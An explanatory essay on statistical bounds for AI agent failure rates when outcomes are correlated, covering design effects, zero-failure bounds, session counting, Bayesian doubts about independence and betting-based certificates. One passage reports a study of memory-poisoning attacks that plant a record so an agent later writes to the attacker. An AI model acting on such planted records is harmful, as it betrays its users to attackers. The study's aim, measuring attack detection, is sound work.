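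When D is estimated from a sum of autocorrelations, the evaluator can choose the degrees of freedom, d, to match the noise in the estimate, because there are no sessions to count. A variance estimate with d degrees of freedom has a relative standard error of about √(2/d). Setting this equal to the relative error in Wolff's formula gives a d of about n/(2K + 1 − D). For 1,000 missions, ten lags and an estimated D of 1.2, d is about 50 and the factor is 0.97. If the log contains 50 failures, the upper limit rises only from 6.43% to 6.45%.

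That small change reflects only the noise in the ten-lag sum and does not account for dependence at longer lags. A more cautious evaluator can calculate the bound from the upper limit for D instead of the estimate. In the earlier example, an estimate of 1.2 had an upper limit of 1.77, which gives a bound of 6.78%. This bound relies on two 95% limits, and the chance that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Setting each limit at 97.5% raises that minimum to 95%.

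Franco and colleagues had more success improving the estimate of D than adjusting the effective sample size with changes like the t factor. They assumed that every stratum had the same intraclass correlation, estimated it from all the data together, and computed the variance from that estimate. They admit that the assumption is unrealistically simple, but the estimate was much less noisy, and in their simulations this outweighed any bias. An evaluator with logs from several similar agents could pool them in the same way, as long as the agents are likely to fail for the same reasons. If one agent keeps a memory between missions and the others don't, a pooled correlation would be too low for that agent.

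Graubard and Korn recommended capping the effective sample size at n when the estimate of D is below 1. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, describes this cap as the default rule.

The evidence from surveys does not transfer perfectly to agents. In both simulation studies, the clusters had at most seven members, far fewer than the missions in a typical session, and the samples had at most 280 members. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* describes a similar concern at a New Zealand agency that wanted intervals for the shares of problem and pathological gamblers, 1.3% and 0.5% of the population. Its analysts worried that their survey had a very different design from the one Graubard and Korn had simulated.

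Both simulation studies also evaluated two-sided intervals, whereas a certificate uses only one side. A two-sided 95% interval can miss 1% of the time on one side and 4% on the other and still look well calibrated, because the total is 5%. The limit on the worse side, used alone as a 97.5% bound, would have only 96% coverage. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) points out that one-sided limits can be harder to get right because the distribution of an observed proportion is skewed.

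### A log without failures has no D to estimate

If every mission passed, the estimated D is zero divided by zero, whichever method the evaluator uses. A log with no failures provides no evidence about whether failures would come in streaks.

In this case, the Ward survey program resets the effective sample size to the full sample size, which amounts to assuming that D is 1. One of its worked examples has 376 sampled visits to doctors by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44, none of them by a patient with congestive heart failure. The program gives a two-sided 95% interval from 0 to 0.98%.

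Another example in the same article suggests that this is too narrow. For Hispanic women aged 65 and over, the sample had 440 visits, some of them by patients with heart failure, and the effective sample size was 119, which gives a D of about 3.7. If the same D applied to the younger men, their upper limit would be 3.6%. Nobody knows whether it does, but a D of 1 is not an obviously better guess. The official standards partly allow for this difficulty by requiring a person to review any estimate based on zero cases before publication.

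Franco and colleagues excluded samples without positive cases from their simulations because any rule for them would be arbitrary. Their coverage figures therefore don't apply to a log with no failures, the case that matters most for a very reliable agent. Any D for such a log has to be a conceded design effect, based on evidence or judgment from outside the log.

### The zero-failure bound for a two-state chain

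An evaluator who assumes a two-state chain does not need the n/D approximation, because the chance of seeing no failures has a simple formula. Salako and Zhao (2022) use this formula to assess safety software in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their method is Bayesian, but the next steps do not require a Bayesian method.

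The first mission passes with probability 1 − p. To find the chance of failure after a pass, note that a log must switch from pass to fail as often as from fail to pass in the long run. Switches from fail to pass make up a share p(1−r) of all steps, because a fraction p of missions fail and a fraction 1−r of those are followed by a pass. Passes make up a share 1−p of missions, so a pass is followed by a failure with probability p(1−r)/(1−p). The remaining n−1 missions must all avoid this, and the chance of no failure in n missions is

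(1−p) × ( 1 − p(1−r)/(1−p) )^(n−1).

As in the independent case, the evaluator sets this chance to 0.05 and solves for p. When p is small, the chance is close to e^(−np(1−r)), which is 5% when np(1−r) is about 3. The 95% upper limit is therefore approximately

3 / ( n(1−r) ).

For 1,000 clean missions and an r of 0.2, the approximation gives an upper bound on p of 0.375%, and the full formula gives 0.372%. Both are between the 0.30% bound for independent missions and the 0.45% bound from dividing n by a D of 1.5. To show that p is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,740 clean missions under this model, compared with 2,995 for independent missions and 4,492 with the n/D correction.

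The difference between the two methods grows with r. The table again assumes 1,000 missions without a failure.

| Repeat-failure probability r | Average streak | Upper limit from the chain | D when failures are rare | Upper limit from n/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.0 | 0.30% | 1 | 0.30% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.59% | 3 | 0.89% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.9% | 19 | 5.5% |

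In the extreme case where r is 1, every later mission repeats the first outcome, so any number of clean missions provides only as much evidence as one. The chance of no failures stays at 1−p, and the upper limit on p is 95%. Salako and Zhao warn more generally that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long test without failing. This can happen because some programs fail on a whole region of similar inputs. A test whose inputs stay outside that region will show no failures, even though the program would fail repeatedly once the inputs entered it.

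### Why a clean log depends on the number of streaks

A log has no failures if and only if it has no streaks of failures. The length that the streaks would have had makes no difference. When failures are rare, streaks start almost independently of one another, so their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If the expected number of streaks is 3, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. A clean log therefore rules out an expected number much above 3. If the average streak has L failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about

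3L / n.

In the two-state chain, a streak continues with probability r after each failure, so L is 1/(1−r), which gives the same result as before.

The design effect depends on the lengths as well, because the total number of failures varies more between repetitions if some streaks are much longer than others. With a Poisson number of streaks, D is the average squared length divided by the average length, which can also be written as

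D = L + V / L,

where V is the variance of the length. At an r of 0.2, L is 1.25 and V is 0.3125, so D is 1.25 + 0.25, or 1.5. The clean log depends only on the 1.25. Dividing n by D adds a further 0.25 for the variation in length, which has no effect on the chance of seeing no streaks at all.

Since V cannot be negative, D is never smaller than L. Under this model, the n/D correction is therefore always cautious enough for a clean log, provided D is right. It can be much more cautious than necessary if streak lengths are very uneven. Suppose 95% of streaks are single failures and 5% are outages that ruin 20 missions each. The average length is 1.95, but D is about 10.7 because the outages account for most of the average squared length. After 1,000 clean missions, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.58% when calculated from streaks and 3.2% with the n/D correction.

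If every failure came from an outage that ruins 20 missions, L and D would both be 20. After a thousand clean missions, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 6%, twenty times the bound under independence. Failures from one cause need not be adjacent in the log. If a server fault spoils every third mission for an hour, L should include all the missions it spoils.

The formula assumes that the log is long compared with the time over which one cause acts. An evaluation that fits within one afternoon gives a day-long fault only one chance to appear, so 1,000 clean missions cannot rule out 3 such faults per 1,000 missions. For causes that last a whole session, the number of sessions limits the evidence. For example, if a bad day ruins every mission run on it, 20 clean days rule out only a share of bad days above 14%, however many missions the evaluator runs each day.

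### Choosing a value from outside the log

The evaluator can estimate L or r from the log of a similar agent that did fail. If an earlier version failed 50 times, and 12 of those failures were directly followed by another, the estimate of r is 0.24. In a two-state chain, what follows one failure is independent of what follows the next, so the evaluator can apply the Clopper–Pearson method to 12 out of 50 and get an upper limit of 0.36 for r. If the new version then passes 1,000 missions without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.46%. This calculation combines two 95% limits, so the guaranteed confidence is only 90%, as with the upper limit for D.

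The old log is useful only if the new version fails in the same way, which is doubtful. Developers often fix the frequent, isolated failures first. The remaining failures may come mostly from outages or corrupted memory, which cause longer streaks of failures. An improved agent can therefore have a larger L than its predecessor even though it fails less often.

Other changes work in the opposite direction. Suppose sessions differ in difficulty, and the standard deviation of the failure rate across sessions is half its mean. An agent that fails 5% of the time then has a D of about 1.6 in sessions of 50. With the same relative variation and a failure rate of 0.3%, D is only 1.04, because when failures are this rare, chance causes most of the variation in failure counts between sessions. A D measured at a high failure rate would then be needlessly cautious for a log with no failures.

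The choice thus depends more on how the new agent would probably fail than on the old value of D. The evaluator can list the plausible causes of failure, estimate how many missions each would spoil before somebody noticed, and use the longest realistic average as L. To improve these estimates, the evaluator can slow a test server or put a false entry in the agent's notes, then count how many missions fail before the agent recovers. These missions belong in a separate log because the failure rate under deliberate damage is not p.

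When failures did occur, D can be measured from the data, and the bound can then assume a larger value to be cautious. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* assumed a design effect of about 1.5, which was 1.31 times the largest it had measured. This lowered its certified lower bound on the success rate by at most 2.69 percentage points. That bound covers several agents working together and uses a different formula from the one here, so the 2.69 points can't be used to estimate how much the same D would lower the bound for a single agent.

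Readers of a certificate may disagree with the evaluator's choice of D, so the evaluator can also report the largest D at which the claim still holds. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 missions without a failure, and the claim is that it fails in at most 0.5% of missions. The claim requires 598 effective missions, so it holds up to a D of 1.67. When the log has no failures, the limit on the average failure streak, L, is nearly the same. A buyer who believes that this agent's failures come one at a time can accept the certificate, but one who has seen a single outage spoil five missions in a row has reason to ask for about 3,000 missions, roughly the number required for an L of 5.

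## Bounds that do not need an estimated design effect

A buyer and an evaluator who disagree about D may still agree on a bound that doesn't use it. The evaluator then has to assume that whole sessions are independent or that the dependence follows a simple model, or else make the claim about each mission's chance of failure given the missions before it.

### Counting sessions instead of missions

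Suppose an evaluator runs S independent sessions of equal length and calls a session bad if any mission in it fails. The failure rate p cannot exceed the probability of a bad session, because the fraction of missions that fail is at most 1 in a bad session and 0 in any other. An upper confidence limit on the probability of a bad session is therefore also an upper limit on p, however strongly mission outcomes are correlated within a session. If none of the S sessions is bad, the one-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/S). Reaching a limit of 5% requires 59 sessions without a failure, and reaching 1% requires 299.

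Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, shows how much this can change a result. The study's attacks plant a record in an agent's memory so that the agent later writes to the attacker. In one experiment, the surrounding software put the planted record directly into the agent's prompt. Across 141 successful attacks, the agent never also retrieved the record with a logged memory call before writing to the attacker.

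If the 141 trials were independent, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would be about 2.6%. But the trials came from nine configurations, each combining a kind of task with a wording of the planted record. Treating configurations as the units raises the upper limit to 33.6%. Leong prefers configurations because the event depends almost entirely on how the record reaches the agent, so repeating a configuration is likely to repeat the outcome.

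Leong had earlier collected 34 successful attacks from seven configurations. Increasing the number of attacks to 141 lowered the Wilson upper limit from 10.2% to 2.65% when calculated by trial, but only from 35.4% to 29.9% when calculated by configuration, because the extra trials added just two configurations. Leong withdrew an earlier claim that the new data had made the bound about four times tighter.

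A session count also depends on evidence that the sessions differ. The experiment had 36 labelled scenarios, which differed partly in how similar the planted record was meant to be to the task. Leong later found that the similarity setting had no effect. Each planted text appeared under three labels, so there were only 12 distinct configurations, three of which produced no successful attacks.

The nine configurations contributed 30, 30, 30, 28, 14, 4, 3, 1 and 1 of the 141 attacks. When the numbers are this unequal, the average over configurations can differ a lot from the average over trials. Suppose one session in ten has 100 missions that all fail, and the others have ten missions each that all pass. The average failure rate per session is 10%, but 53% of all missions fail, so a limit on the average over sessions doesn't apply to the average over missions.

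For the average over trials, Leong assumes the worst case, in which all trials in a configuration share one outcome. The design effect is then 26.3 (the sum of the squared group sizes divided by 141), which leaves an effective sample size of 5.4. The Wilson limit is 41.7%, compared with 29.9% for the average over configurations. An evaluator should decide which average the certificate concerns before choosing a limit.

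A limit this severe is justified when missions in a session tend to share one outcome and the claim covers new sessions. It is also a reasonable default when the log has no failures and there is no outside evidence about the correlation. It is unnecessarily severe when missions in the same session share very little. For example, 50 sessions of 20 missions with no failures give an upper limit of 5.8%, but the limit would be 0.30% if all 1,000 missions were independent.

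Counting sessions still assumes that they are independent draws from the population the claim covers, but Leong chose the tasks and wordings. Someone who understands the software may have good reason to think the event is much rarer than 33.6%, but that reason comes from knowing how the software works, not from the 141 trials.

The method is also crude when failures are common. In the earlier log of 20 sessions with 50 missions each, ten sessions had five failures and ten had none. Ten bad sessions out of 20 give an upper limit of 70%. A better exact method is to pick one mission at random from each session before looking at the outcomes. The 20 picks are independent and have the right average failure rate, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for them. They would include one failure on average, and one failure in 20 gives a limit of 21.6%. Using the estimated design effect gave a limit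 of 7.4% for the same log, because it used all 1,000 missions.

### Stating a doubt about independence

An assessor with too few sessions can model the dependence instead, for example with Klotz's two-state chain. The zero-failure bound for that chain in the previous section requires a value for the repeat-failure probability r, which the assessor cannot estimate from a log with no failures.

Salako and Zhao's Bayesian method lets the assessor stay unsure about r. The assessor states probabilities before testing, and the method then computes the probability, given the log, that p is at most some target b. A confidence of 95% in this sense depends on the probabilities stated before testing and does not guarantee 95% coverage over repeated evaluations.

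The assessor makes four statements:

- a full probability distribution for p before any testing
- the probability that successive outcomes are negatively correlated, so that r is below p
- the probability that they are positively correlated, so that r is above p
- that the prior confidence in the target is at least the first of these two probabilities, and at most one minus the second.

Any remaining probability is assigned to independence. The assessor does not have to specify how strong a correlation would be or which failure rates it would accompany. Many joint distributions of p and r fit the four statements, and Salako and Zhao find the one that gives the least confidence in the target after a log with no failures.

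That worst distribution places the doubt about positive correlation on failure rates above the target, with r equal to 1. An agent that misses the target then produces a clean log with probability 1 − p, however long the log is. The distribution places the doubt about negative correlation on failure rates below the target, with r equal to 0, which makes a clean log slightly less likely for a good agent.

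No other kind of dependence could make a clean log more likely at a given failure rate p, because the first mission has to pass, which happens with probability 1 − p. So it matters little for this part of the calculation that the two-state chain is too simple to describe real failures.

Salako and Zhao use a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors applied to a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. One of their example priors is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10,000, which gives a 63% chance that the system meets the target before testing. The table shows the results of their formula for this prior, with the probabilities of positive and negative correlation set at 5% each.

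| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

With the doubts included, confidence peaks at about 83% and then falls. A long log with no failures is unlikely unless the failure rate is extremely low or the outcomes are strongly correlated. The prior gives little weight to extremely low rates, so the weight of the good systems shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The 5% doubt keeps nearly its full weight and eventually outweighs them. Salako and Zhao prove that the lowest confidence tends to zero if positive correlation has any nonzero probability.

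Doubt about negative correlation had no visible effect in the examples, even when the doubt was large. Assuming independence also caused little error early in testing, especially when the assessor was already confident in the system. But it gave very optimistic results when most of the confidence was meant to come from a long log without failures.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, cite two ordinary reasons that Strigini gave in 1996 for taking positive correlation seriously. A first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make later runs more likely to fail, or the environment may become steadily more stressful. For an agent, these could be a false entry in its notes and a server slowly becoming overloaded.

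In this companion paper, the assessor no longer needs a full distribution for p, only a lowest possible failure rate, the confidence that p meets a stricter engineering goal, and the two probabilities of correlation. After 100,000 clean tests, with an engineering goal of one failure in 100,000, the 99% bound is 4.7 failures per 100,000 if the tests are certainly independent. Salako and Zhao report that a 0.35% probability of positive correlation raises the bound to one failure in ten, more than 2,000 times higher.

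To see why the bound jumps, suppose the assessor is 70% confident in the engineering goal, a value that reproduces the first bound. A system that just meets the goal has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, so this possibility has a weight of 0.70 × 0.37, or 0.26. For 99% confidence, the possibilities above the bound can have a total weight of at most 1/99 of that, or 0.0026. A doubt of 0.2% is within this limit and raises the bound only to 6.2 per 100,000. A doubt of 0.35% exceeds the limit by itself, so no bound of that order can reach 99% confidence. Few assessors could justify choosing one of these doubts over the other.

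Clean tests don't eventually reduce confidence if the software might have no faults. With a 70% chance of perfection and a 5% chance of positive correlation, the lowest confidence rises towards about 93% as clean tests accumulate. Salako and Zhao consider perfection possible for a simple reactor protection system but not for self-driving software. Perfection is hardly more plausible for an agent working on open-ended tasks than for self-driving software.

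A few failures can also help, because a log with both passes and failures rules out r = 1, where the first outcome would repeat forever. Confidence can then approach certainty as later missions pass, although each extra failure greatly increases the number of passes needed. This also depends on the prior statements. If the failures are isolated and the doubt about positive correlation is at least as large as the confidence in the engineering goal, the lowest confidence is zero however many missions pass.

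Confidence therefore collapses in the table because r can be 1 or very close to it. If an assessor could rule out values above 0.9, the lowest confidence would be 84% after 100,000 clean tests and over 99.9% after a million. An earlier version's log may justify such a limit if it shows many failures followed by passes and the new version fails in the same way.

### Betting against the claim

The third approach assumes nothing about how outcomes depend on one another and needs no prior. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* presents it as a certificate that remains valid even if the evaluator looks at the results after every mission and stops at any time.

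Suppose the evaluator wants to show that an agent passes more than 95% of its missions. The opposing hypothesis is that every mission has at most a 95% chance of passing, given the outcomes of all earlier missions. The evaluator tests it with imaginary bets, starting with a wealth of 1. Before each mission, the evaluator bets on a pass at odds that would be fair if the chance were exactly 95%. In symbols, the wealth is multiplied after each mission by

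1 + λ(y − p₀),

where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, p₀ is 0.95, and λ is the size of the bet. The evaluator can choose λ anew for each mission, but only from earlier outcomes, and must keep it below 1/p₀ so that the wealth cannot become negative.

If the hypothesis is true, no way of betting makes the wealth grow on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 95% certificate, α is 0.05, so the evaluator issues the certificate if the wealth reaches 20. Even if the evaluator stops betting as soon as that happens, the average final wealth is still at most 1, so no more than one evaluation in 20 can end with a wealth of 20.

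The largest possible bet multiplies the wealth by almost 1/0.95 after each pass, so the wealth reaches 20 after 59 passes in a row. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires the same number of clean missions. But a single failure would wipe out nearly all the wealth. An evaluator who expects the agent to pass 98% of the time would do better with a λ of 0.63. Each pass then multiplies the wealth by 1.032 and each failure multiplies it by 0.4, so one failure cancels the gain from about 30 passes. If the agent does pass 98% of the time, the wealth takes roughly 250 missions on average to reach 20.

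A bad choice of λ delays the certificate but doesn't make a false one more likely. In a simulation in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the average time to a certificate ranged from 14.6 missions with a good bet to 403.9 with a very small one. The evaluator can also divide the initial wealth among several values of λ. With five equal shares, the total is always at least a fifth of what the best of the five would have reached with all the initial wealth.

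A certificate stays valid after it is issued, even if the wealth later falls, because Ville's inequality covers the whole run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* confirms that its software keeps a certificate in force through 340 consecutive failures. This is correct because rejecting the hypothesis being tested means only that at least one mission had more than a 95% chance of passing, given the past. It doesn't mean that the agent still works well or that its long-run success rate is above 95%.

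The same paper illustrates the difference with an extreme example, in which one fair coin toss decides whether every mission in an evaluation passes or every mission fails. An evaluator tests the hypothesis that the chance of passing is at most 1/2, with λ equal to 1, so each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.5. After eight passes the wealth is 1.5⁸, or 25.6, and the evaluator issues a certificate. This happens in half of all evaluations instead of 5%, although the success rate over many repetitions of the evaluation is only 1/2.

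Once the first mission has passed, the second is certain to pass, so the hypothesis about conditional chances is false and Ville's inequality still holds. The certificate is wrong only if someone reads it as a claim about the long-run rate.

Less extreme dependence can cause the same mistake. The earlier agent with one bad day in five fails 3% of its missions on an ordinary day and 5% over the year. An evaluator who runs 1,000 missions on one ordinary afternoon might test a 5% failure rate with bets suited to a true rate of 3%. The wealth ends above 20 if at most 33 missions fail, which happens about three quarters of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* is right that the certificate needs no independence assumption, but a good spell can still produce a certificate that the yearly rate doesn't justify.

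### The average chance of failure during the run

A *confidence sequence* gives more information than a single certificate. It is a series of intervals, one after each mission, and the probability that every interval contains its target is at least 95%. When missions are dependent, the natural target is the average conditional failure probability. If pᵢ is the probability that mission i fails given everything before it, the target after n missions is the average of p₁ to pₙ, which can change as the run continues.

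Ville's inequality gives an upper limit for this average. Choose a positive number λ before the run and let c be 1 − e^(−λ). Multiply an imaginary wealth by e^(c·pᵢ) for each mission, and also by e^(−λ) if the mission fails. The average effect of the second step is a factor of 1 − c·pᵢ, which is never more than e^(−c·pᵢ), so the wealth does not grow on average. Nobody can calculate this wealth, because the pᵢ are unknown, but it still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it stays below 20 and x missions have failed so far, then

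average of the pᵢ < (λx + ln 20) / (cn).

For the running example of 50 failures in 1,000 missions, a λ of 0.33 gives a limit of 6.9%, compared with 6.3% from Clopper–Pearson. For 1,000 missions with no failures, a large λ such as 5 gives 0.30%, the same as under independence. A fixed λ suits only some failure counts and run lengths, but the evaluator can spread the 5% error over several values of λ. With five values, one of them near 0.4, the limit for 50 failures rises to about 7.5%.

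These limits are surprisingly tight for a method that allows any dependence because they bound the run's average pᵢ, which changes with the conditions. If the server is slow during the run, the pᵢ rise along with the failure count. In the coin example, a run that passes every mission has a 1/2 chance of failure on the first mission and 0 on the rest. Over 1,000 missions, the average is 0.05%, below the 0.30% limit, while the long-run failure rate is 50%. The bound does not cover the variation in this average between runs, and that variation makes up much of a large design effect.

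A bound on the run's average may be enough for a developer who wants to know how an agent behaved in a particular test, but a buyer who wants to know how it will behave next month needs the conditional probabilities to average out to the long-run rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) explains how random sampling can achieve this when the population has several known parts, such as kinds of task. If the evaluator draws each item at random, with each part sampled in proportion to its share of the population, and the average within each part does not depend on earlier results, then every draw has the population average as its conditional mean. A single confidence sequence for the combined results then covers that average.

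The evaluator can also sample in other proportions and correct for them with weights. For example, if customers send 80% of their missions in office hours but the evaluator runs only half of its missions in those hours, the office-hours missions get a weight of 1.6 and the others 0.4. Without the weights, the confidence sequence would cover the average for the evaluator's mix of missions instead of the customers' mix. Hait also calculates how much wider the interval becomes if the evaluator keeps a separate confidence sequence for each part and combines them afterwards. With four equal parts, the combined interval is at least twice as wide, so reaching the same precision takes about four times as many missions.

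Random sampling of tasks doesn't correct for a slow server that affects all of them, because the average within each part then depends on the day. The evaluator can fix this by betting once per session. If the evaluator draws days independently at random, the expected failure rate on the next day is the long-run rate, whatever happened on earlier days. Missions on the same day can depend on each other in any way.

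In the log of 20 sessions, a bet near the largest possible size multiplies the wealth by 1/p₀ for each of the ten clean sessions and by 0.9/p₀ for each of the ten with 10% failures. The wealth reaches 20 for every p₀ up to 81.7%, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 18.3%. This is lower than the 21.6% obtained by picking one mission per session, but far above the 7.4% obtained with the estimated design effect.
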